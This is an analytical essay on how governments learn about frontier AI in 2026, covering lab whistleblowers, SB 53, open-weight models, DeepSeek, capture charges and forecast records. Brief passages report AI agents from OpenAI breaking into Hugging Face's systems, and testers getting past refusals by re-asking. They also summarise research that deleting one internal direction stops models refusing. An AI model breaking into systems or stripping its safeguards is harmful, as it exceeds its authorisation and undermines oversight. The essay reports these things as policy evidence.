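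David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public at the start of October. He says he led the writing of the safety reports for the company's major launches, 12 of them according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). Governments read those reports, which are among the main public documents about OpenAI's models. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", that OpenAI's culture was "broken", and that its sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care. He proposed running AI labs more like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

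Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing systems early and fixing problems as they appear. He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow with the systems' abilities. Altman had recommended it to senators in 2023. More than three years passed before someone who had documented the launches publicly argued against it, and he had to resign to do so. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices, which may be true but does not address his claim that the method itself produces the failures.

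On 16 September a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders that the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" demanded a strong response. Yet their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), did not include whistleblower protection among its minimum demands, only among other measures that deserved attention. Republican senators then blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and on 29 September the leading executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

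### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American law written for this situation. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, which includes false statements about such risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Developers also may not use contracts to prevent these reports. Covered employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report.

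The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once the employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That rule addresses Sayidali and colleagues' complaint about the January firing. However, a worry about a chatbot's effect on children would not count as a catastrophic risk under the law.

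Most lab staff are not "covered employees" under SB 53, which limits the term to those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors and unpaid advisers, which would have helped the outside specialists whom labs hire to attack their models before release. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards. The law also does not protect anyone who goes to the press. The table applies the law's tests to three people who spoke out, although Saunders testified before the law existed.

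| Speaker | Job concerned with risk? | Protected recipient? | Protected subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders, on weak security | Arguably | Possibly, if a Senate committee counts as a federal authority | Arguably |
| Coxon, on the race between labs | Probably not | No, he posted on X | Probably not |
| Robinson, on OpenAI's culture | Probably | No, he wrote in a magazine | Unclear |

California's older whistleblower law covers all employees, but only when they report a breach of some law or regulation. Every new legal duty for labs therefore widens what their staff can safely report. Stock-market listings could have a similar effect, since federal law protects employees of listed companies who report that the company has misled its shareholders. A researcher who knew that a prospectus misdescribed the company's safety testing could report this to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

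Grassley's federal bill would fill some of the gaps. It would protect employees and independent contractors who report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal an AI system, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the failure broke no law. They could report to regulators, to Congress or inside the company, and could not sign this right away in an employment contract. Anyone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could later go to court. But the Labor Department would decide whether the company had retaliated, and nobody would be responsible for finding out whether the reported danger was real.

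Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress in August 2026 to widen such proposals before passing them. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. State protection may not last either. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If the draft overrode SB 53's employment clauses without replacing them, lab staff would have less protection than they do now.

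### How much weight to give those who speak

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He pointed out that he had nothing to gain by inflating the company's value, which answers the common suspicion that talk of doom is a form of advertising. The answer is less complete for OpenAI, because he still holds shares in it. Giving up the Anthropic equity shows that he meant what he wrote, but not that he was right, since people also give up money for mistaken beliefs and he had no special knowledge of the future that worried him. Saunders's claim about security, by contrast, described something he had been in a position to see, and OpenAI's access records could have confirmed or refuted it.

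An official also cannot learn much from a single resignation about what the people who stayed think. At a lab with 3,000 researchers, she might see one public resignation whether 2 per cent of them (60 people) or 40 per cent (1,200) consider the lab reckless. The letter that more than 1,300 employees of the frontier labs signed in July 2026, asking for tools to slow down automated AI development, is better evidence of how widespread the concern is. But she learns less from it about any particular lab, because a text that so many people will sign has to leave out what only a few of them know.

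Public statements from former lab staff also come mostly from the worried, because someone who finds the safety rules excessive can move to a less cautious competitor without explaining why in public. Those who do speak out tend to share their former employers' expectations about AI. Coxon thinks that AI will soon be able to hack anything and transform whole fields overnight, which is close to what the labs tell investors, though he disagrees with them about whether to keep going. Adding him to the ten insiders in the earlier example may therefore do little to reduce their shared error, even though he has no stake in Anthropic's success. He can correct a company's account of its own conduct much better than its forecasts. To check the forecasts, officials need people who never joined a lab, or who left with other worries, as Mitchell and Harris did.

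The shared picture may be correct. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, many of them outside the labs. The typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10 per cent when asked about losing control of advanced AI. Only about one in six of those contacted replied, so the survey also has a selection problem.

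### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He argues that safety work inside the labs is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of shipping the next model. As a warning, he writes that for years he played down colleagues' fears because he needed to believe that his life's work could do no harm. He concedes that staff have real reasons to stay, above all their access to far more information than the public has.

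In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of an organisation that is going wrong can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. When people leave, managers learn that something is wrong but not what it is. The people who care most about quality also tend to leave first, so managers lose the best-informed complaints. Voice is more informative but takes effort and courage, and it works better when managers believe that the complainers might leave.

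Hirschman also saw that members cannot escape the harms of some organisations by resigning. A safety researcher who leaves a lab still lives in the world that its models affect. Hirschman thought people in that position had a special reason to stay. With the Vietnam War in mind, he wrote that the more dangerous a government's course, the more it needs some doubters inside when the crisis comes. But he also saw a danger in staying, because officials who privately opposed the war could always tell themselves that they were preventing something worse, and their colleagues learned to expect their objections and discount them. Coxon describes something similar among lab staff. In a remark to Time that Bengio quotes, he speaks of an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accept the race and put their heads down.

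If safety staff took Bengio's advice to leave the labs, officials would gain many outside witnesses at once, who would no longer depend on a lab salary but would still be bound by confidentiality agreements. Their knowledge would soon be out of date. If Anthropic's models really are improving at about twice their old pace, what former staff know about them goes out of date about twice as fast. Each lab would also have fewer people likely to notice and object when a test is dropped. SB 53's protections cover current staff in safety jobs, the people Bengio is asking to leave, and an anonymous reporting channel is of little use once its likely users have left.

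Bengio would answer that the inside witnesses have mostly kept quiet, and that the race leaves no time to wait for better whistleblower law. He has an interest too, since the letter recruits for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI, to which Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million. But departures came before the most candid public statements of the year. Hubinger and Marks wrote theirs in reply to Coxon, and Amodei's essay followed within four days. Coxon's resignation was not the only cause, since the July break-ins by AI agents had already pushed the labs towards slowing down. Still, the sequence fits Hirschman's view that voice grows stronger when exit is a real possibility.

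Officials lose less knowledge when departing staff go somewhere that still has access. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR about two weeks before Coxon resigned. In Benton (2026), *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, he says it is partly luck that Anthropic has had no incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. At METR he can use what he learned at the lab to decide what to ask for. Few people can follow him, because METR is small. For most safety staff, the realistic alternative to leaving is what Hubinger did, which also helps officials. He said in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and while he works there, officials can ask him whether it has one now.

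## What challengers and open-weight developers know, and what they want

Anthropic employees such as Hubinger can tell officials what the company plans to do, but not what a team in Hangzhou will achieve on a tenth of the budget. Labs mostly learn about their rivals as everyone else does, by reading their papers and trying their products. Challengers and people who build on open-weight models know some things first-hand that incumbents understand poorly or have little reason to mention. They also have money at stake, so their evidence needs as much checking as the labs' does.

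### What the closed labs see poorly

One example is the cost of running a model that is behind the frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports hacking tests of two Chinese open-weight models, each paired with an Anthropic model. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In an older pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost 28 cents. These figures use the developers' advertised prices for running the models, so they don't show training costs. Anthropic could have made the same comparison, but publishing it would have advertised its competitors.

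Closed labs also see only their own customers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, surveyed developers for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that 79 per cent used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones, and half used both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach finished products. Developers blamed computing costs (27 per cent) more often than weak performance (17 per cent). An official who heard only that businesses prefer closed models might conclude that open ones were not good enough, when many of the businesses had trouble running them.

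People adapt open models for uses that labs would not have planned. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on phones with no signal.

A closed lab could easily miss that its safety filters can block defensive security work. Hugging Face tried to analyse an attack with commercial frontier models after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' filters blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. Staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. In a closed lab's records, the blocked requests would probably look like hacking attempts that the filters had stopped.

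Some research requires access to a model's weights. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found, in each of 13 open chat models, a single pattern of internal activity that controlled whether the model refused harmful requests. Deleting that pattern mostly stopped the refusals. Outsiders could not have done this through a chat window. A provider can also change or withdraw a closed model mid-study, whereas a downloaded model stays the same. AISI does some of its own safety research on open-weight models for reasons like these.

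Small teams know best how much rules burden them. Many proposed rules apply to any model above some threshold of size or ability. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that as the frontier advances, a threshold that covers only the largest firms today will later cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He expects the cost of a given capability to fall about tenfold each year. If so, a rule covering a capability that costs $100 million to build this year would apply to $1 million projects in two years.

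Ball also notes that developers often cannot monitor how people use a model once its weights are public. A duty to monitor users would add a running cost for OpenAI, but it would in effect ban many open-weight developers from releasing their models. Ball proposes regulating large companies instead of models and thinks safety rules for those companies are justified.

### The 2024 consultation on open weights

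The US government asked these groups for their views in February 2024, when the Commerce Department sought public comment for a report on powerful models with widely available weights. President Biden's executive order on AI had required the report. The department received 326 comments, mostly from individuals.

The department's report, published in July 2024, recommended no restrictions on open weights for the time being. It concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future. It assessed "marginal risk", the danger that an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, web searches and other tools. A model that explains how to send a convincing scam email, for example, adds little risk because scammers already have other ways to write one. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had set out this test in *On the Societal Impact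 of Open Foundation Models*, published the month the consultation opened.

The government heard from open-weight developers and outside researchers and ended up close to what most of them wanted, but it is less clear that their comments made the difference. Aaronson and Moreno could not trace the comments' influence through the report. Meta, which then released its main models openly and had one of the largest lobbying operations in Washington, also favored openness. A consultation in which no big company wanted openness would have been a better test of whether smaller participants have influence.

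The report also advised the government to track how long open models took to match closed ones, a delay that was front-page news within six months.

### DeepSeek and the size of America's lead

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that grew out of a hedge fund, released a model that seemed to contradict what American officials and executives had been saying about the US lead in AI. The episode is unusual because officials had given a numerical estimate of that lead only a week earlier.

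On 13 January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced new limits on exports of AI chips. "The U.S. leads the world in AI now," said the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the Associated Press reported an official estimate that American models were six to 18 months ahead of rivals such as China's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had sounded more confident in 2023, when an investor in India asked him whether a few engineers with $10 million could build something substantial. He replied that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", but that they should try anyway. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, put the American lead over China at two or three years. By December he was saying that China had caught up remarkably in six months.

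DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January. R1 works through a problem in text before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 did, and its scores in mathematics and coding were close to o1's. Anyone could download it. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output, and OpenAI charged $60 for o1. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long each open-weight model took to match a score that a closed model on sale had already reached. R1 took 130 days, a little over four months, which is below the bottom of the official range.

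Most of the shock came instead from the reported cost of training V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1. DeepSeek's technical report in December had put it at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 an hour for 2.788 million hours of chip time, or about eight weeks on 2,048 chips. Many people compared this with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered.

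The V3 report had stated plainly that the figure covered only the final training run. The table shows what else a lab has to pay for.

| Cost | Amount | In the $5.576 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run of V3 | $5.576 million | Yes |
| Turning V3 into R1 | $294,000, as DeepSeek disclosed in *Nature* in September 2025 | No |
| Earlier experiments and failed attempts | Not published | No |
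| Salaries | Not published | No |
| Servers | About $1.6 billion, as the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated | No |

DeepSeek used its servers for much else besides V3, so adding up the rows would exaggerate as badly in the other direction. The fair comparison is with another company's final run. Only an Anthropic insider could have supplied that figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Dario Amodei did, writing that the model had cost "a few $10M's to train". DeepSeek had therefore spent several times less than Anthropic, but not hundreds of times less. Amodei judged V3 close to American models seven to ten months older, and thought its low cost was roughly what the usual yearly fall in training costs would predict. He published the figure in an essay arguing for tighter controls on chip exports, which would also hold back a competitor, but that does not make the figure wrong.

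R1 did little to change American officials' policy positions. President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. David Sacks wrote that it showed Trump had been right to scrap Biden's order on AI. Howard Lutnick, then the nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that export controls needed tariffs behind them. Each had favored the policy before R1 came out. Officials did revise their estimate of the American lead, and in June 2025 Sacks said China was perhaps three to six months behind. Altman also changed his mind, telling Reddit users that OpenAI would keep "less of a lead than we did in previous years" and had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. In August OpenAI released two open-weight models, a month after the administration's AI Action Plan had told agencies to encourage such models.

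The government also did its own testing, and in September 2025 the Commerce Department's testing centre reported that DeepSeek's best model trailed the best American ones and that an American model could match its performance for 35 per cent less on average. The centre priced DeepSeek against one of OpenAI's small models, whereas the British test, in which DeepSeek was about 45 times cheaper, used Anthropic's flagship of eight months before. An official who saw only one of these results would get the wrong idea about how Chinese and American prices compared.

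There is little evidence that insiders were to blame for the original estimate. In November 2024 Cottier and colleagues, who work at an independent research group, had put open models about a year behind closed ones, which is in the middle of the official range. By Amodei's assessment of V3, even the official range held up. Officials and investors were badly surprised by the cost figure, but nobody had withheld it. DeepSeek had published it, with its caveat, four weeks before the market fell, in a technical report that few people in Washington had any reason to read because it came from a foreign challenger. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the surprise was also overdone, since nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but a benchmark score does not show how useful a model is.

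### Open-weight models in late 2026

The best open-weight models now do valuable work. Cloutier and colleagues say that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic commercially successful. Estimates of how far they trail the leading models depend on who is measuring and what they measure.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Months behind |
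|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 3 |
| Raschka, general ability, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 6 |
| Epoch AI, general ability, average since January 2026 | The best at each date | 4 |
| AISI, hacking, summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

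The measured gap also depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind 29 days later, because no better open model had appeared. An official who checks on the day of a release sees the gap at its smallest. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap is probably longer. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, each month of delay also means missing more progress than it used to.

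The gap does not seem to be closing steadily. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 95 and Amazon Ergo 175. The gap in hacking ability was six to ten months through most of 2025 and may have narrowed since, but AISI warns that its result doesn't show whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

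Open-weight developers are poor sources on the safety of their own models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could be used for either weapons or medicine. The model refused none of them. V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Users who have the weights can remove even good safeguards, and the developer cannot recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

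The American vetting framework exempts open-weight models, as Dahlkamp and colleagues reported. The exemption looks odd because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after release, whereas a company could still withdraw the models that officials do review. It is easier to defend while open models trail closed ones, because any ability they acquire will usually have appeared in a closed model some months before, giving officials and cyber defenders time to prepare. If an open model led the field, they would not have that warning.

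### Who gains from open weights

In July 2026 Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, and the White House began to consider banning Chinese open models. On 24 July a group of companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (hosted by Microsoft, 2026), that presents open weights as a way for Americans to control the technology they rely on. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) notes that none of the first 25 companies to sign sold access to a closed frontier model. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

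They had commercial reasons, several of which Forlini (2026) describes in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and its biggest customers among the closed labs are trying to design their own chips. Replit builds its product on other companies' models, and its president told Forlini that Chinese competition would "apply some price pressure". Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) concluded that the industry was dividing along economic lines, with infrastructure companies in favour of open weights and frontier labs more sceptical.

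This fits Nvidia well, but OpenAI and Google sell mostly closed models and signed anyway. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared a government that decides which models companies may offer. That is plausible, but fear of cheap rivals would have explained a refusal to sign just as well. When a company's interests can explain either choice, they give officials a reason to check its claims but little evidence of whether those claims are true.

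OpenAI had taken a different position 16 months earlier. In its March 2025 proposals for the AI Action Plan, it called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", and urged the United States and its closest partners to ban Chinese-made models that violated users' privacy or created security risks such as theft of intellectual property. DeepSeek was offering a model similar to o1 at about a twenty-seventh of the price. The concern about data had some basis, since Chinese law can oblige companies to help the intelligence services. But it applied much less to DeepSeek's weights than to its app, because an American company can run the weights on its own servers without sending anything to China. OpenAI offered no public proof of state control. A spokeswoman then said that it did not want to stop people using models like DeepSeek's and was proposing conditions under which countries could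 buy American computing power. An official who remembered only the word "ban" from OpenAI's proposals would have misunderstood its position.

Anthropic did not sign the July letter. Amodei wrote that he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He asked instead for chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on another model's answers), and safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The first two would slow the Chinese labs that compete with Anthropic. He also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. In biology, he argued on Anthropic's website, an attacker might make a virus quickly while a defence takes years. He wanted pre-release tests to settle such questions. That is a reasonable way to resolve a dispute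 between interested parties, though Anthropic's rivals would find some of those tests harder to pass.

According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), by mid-October the US government had neither banned Chinese open models nor put their makers on its trade blacklist, though there were limits on government purchases.

Venture investors have been the most consistent opponents of regulation. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) found them and the founders they back "ebullient" in San Francisco that October, after the White House chose a voluntary safety pact over rules. They see the accounts of hundreds of small companies, so they know what a compliance officer costs a team of ten. But they profit when those companies grow fast, and they bear little of any harm a model causes. Investors who speak for small companies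 can also have ties to large ones. Andreessen Horowitz, which lobbies for what it calls "Little Tech", manages tens of billions of dollars and has held shares in OpenAI. In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI rules.

Challengers can mislead legislators as well. In a June 2024 letter, Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, told California lawmakers that SB 1047 could send developers to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. The bill's criminal penalty was for perjury, meaning knowingly false statements to the state. The bill was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few of the start-ups that signed the letter could have afforded.

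### Accusing others of capture

These groups most often accuse the labs of seeking regulatory capture. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how American laws against Sunday alcohol sales pleased both Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally and wanted the shops shut. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied this to AI, casting sincere safety campaigners as the Baptists and chief executives who wanted protection from competitors as the bootleggers. That October Yann LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture of the industry. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was giving its models away and stood to lose from rules on open weights.

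The charge of regulatory capture may be right, but it is also a form of lobbying, because it helps to defeat a rule without any discussion of what the rule does. An accused lab finds it hard to answer because critics take its support for a rule as proof of capture, and if it opposes the rule, a weakened law would also count as capture under Wei and colleagues' broader definition. An official who discounted every lab that asked for regulation, but no company that opposed it, would hear only one side of the industry.

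Sacks has made the charge more than anyone else in government. In July 2026 he wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open source competition" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). As evidence that the labs' safety filters were holding America back, he cited 15 security bugs that, according to one developer who had used Kimi K3, the model fixed after American models refused. Hugging Face's experience suggests that the general complaint is fair, but Sacks, a White House adviser, was repeating an anecdote that suited him, a habit critics usually fear officials will learn from the labs. In November 2025 the New York Times counted at least 449 holdings with ties to AI among Sacks's investments, and he rejected its suggestion of a conflict of interest.

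After Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, Sacks accused the labs of wanting to form a cartel. The conservative commentator Erick Erickson makes the fullest case for that view in *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in the Alpena News. His best point is that Amodei asked for audits and transparency but did not mention liability for the harm that products do. An audit costs roughly the same whatever the size of the company. A $1 million audit is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a lab with $5 billion and 20 per cent for a start-up with $5 million. Liability grows with how much a product is used, so it would cost Anthropic far more than a start-up.

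His other arguments are weaker. He warns that if Congress required approval for models above a certain size, Anthropic would clear the threshold and start-ups would not, but a start-up below the threshold would need no approval. Ball's worry that the threshold will eventually catch small firms is more serious, and legislators can address it by exempting small companies, as California did when it limited SB 53's strictest requirements to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Erickson also writes that the four-month gap between open and closed models will close on its own unless Washington keeps it open, whereas Raschka's measurements show no steady trend since 2024.

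An official can test the charge by looking at what people said before they had a company to protect. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, so he did not invent his concern to sell Claude. A sincere chief executive can still favour the version of a rule that suits his company, so the official would also have to work out what the rule would cost each firm.

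### The lawsuit over a slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini took the cartel argument to court, suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in northern California on behalf of all paying subscribers (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed it. They trace the agreement back to the July letter from lab employees, which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

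The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask Congress for rules or for an exemption. They object to rivals replacing competition with a private agreement. American courts have been strict about such agreements even when the motive was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by saying that low bids led to dangerous buildings. But plaintiffs have to show an agreement, not just similar behaviour by rivals, and the four executives who praised the same essay may not have made one. Courts also generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, and much of what the executives endorsed was a request for government action.

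Officials seldom hear from subscribers on this subject. Most of the people who told the government about a slowdown in September worked for labs, invested in them or worried about extinction. The plaintiffs have their own stake, and their lawyers would normally take a share of any settlement. But Nick Rowley, who leads the legal team, also warned that AI could kill everyone if companies controlled safety through private deals, so the suit is more than a demand for faster chatbots.

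The dispute affects what governments can learn. In 2025 Ball warned that labs risk breaking antitrust law when they share safety information directly, and suggested that government or another third party act as a go-between. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the labs need not wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Without a waiver, cautious lawyers may tell the labs not to share information about how fast their models are improving, and officials would then have to collect it from each company and combine it themselves. That is more work, but rivals who have not agreed on their account beforehand are more likely to expose one another's omissions. If the case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs may also obtain internal messages about the pace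 of development that no government has seen.

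## Whether reliance on insiders has made governments wrong

Until a court or a committee sees those messages, the best check on what labs have told governments about the pace of AI is to compare dated forecasts with what happened. Insiders have said for years that AI would improve very quickly. If they gave officials a false picture, they should have predicted much faster progress than occurred, and people with less at stake should have made more accurate forecasts.

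### Forecasts that have come due

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The participants were 80 subject experts and 89 superforecasters, people chosen for their outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on them. Four of those 38 questions were about what AI models could do. The table gives the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

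| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. All four results reflect the same fact, that language models improved faster than people expected. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by only about 3 to 1. If the results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would make the experts' picture about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters'.

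These experts were not all insiders, and the published scores do not separate lab staff from academics. The institute's later project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), does record where its experts work. Its 339 experts make new forecasts roughly every month. The replies in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) came from 63 computer scientists, 57 people in the AI industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The institute found only small differences between the four expert groups, but the leaders of AI companies expect much faster change than any of them. An official would therefore hear forecasts of slower change from people who work in the industry than from the chief executives she is more likely to meet.

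Since then, events have been closer to the executives' view than to the panel's. In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of the problems on a hard coding benchmark in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, so a little luck could have changed the score a lot.

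The same thing happened in the spring of 2026 with METR's measure of the longest software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model can complete four times out of five. The median expert surveyed expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. Anthropic's staff had already been using that model when the experts answered.

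Academics have also moved towards the labs' view. The median date AI researchers gave for human-level AI was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in a 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the researchers were learning from events or following an old habit of predicting that such AI is 15 to 25 years away. The superforecasters, who had the longest timelines in 2022, have changed their minds most. On a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, where credit cards score 7 and electricity 8, their average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public's hardly changed.

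Insiders' dated forecasts are easier to find in speeches and submissions than in tournaments. In March 2025, Anthropic's response to the White House consultation on the AI Action Plan said it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. That now looks nearly right for mathematics. Nobody has shown it in most other disciplines, though a few months remain in the forecast window. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert gave 2050 as the date for artificial general intelligence. That test was stricter because it required a system to outdo nine in ten professionals in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

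Dario Amodei's shorter-term prediction was less accurate. Also in March 2025, he said AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Six months later, this was roughly true of some teams at Anthropic but plainly false of the software industry as a whole.

A biased source can still be the most accurate one available. Suppose AI will pass some milestone in 2031, and a lab that wants to impress investors predicts 2028, while a panel with no stake in the answer predicts 2045. An official who believed the lab would be off by three years, compared with 14 for one who believed the panel.

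But AI progressed quickly in these years, which favoured anyone who expected fast progress, whatever their reason. The 2022 tournament also asked about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, and on climate technology this made them less accurate. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. If insiders have done well on AI because they always expect fast progress, they will do badly when it slows, and officials will not have been able to foresee this from their record.

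### Money, risk and jobs

Benchmarks are the easiest thing to forecast and score, but a survey that the newsletter AI Digest ran around the start of 2025 also asked about money, danger and public opinion. The 421 forecasters were not, as a group, lab staff, but many saw AI much as the labs do. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

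| Question | Level when asked | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
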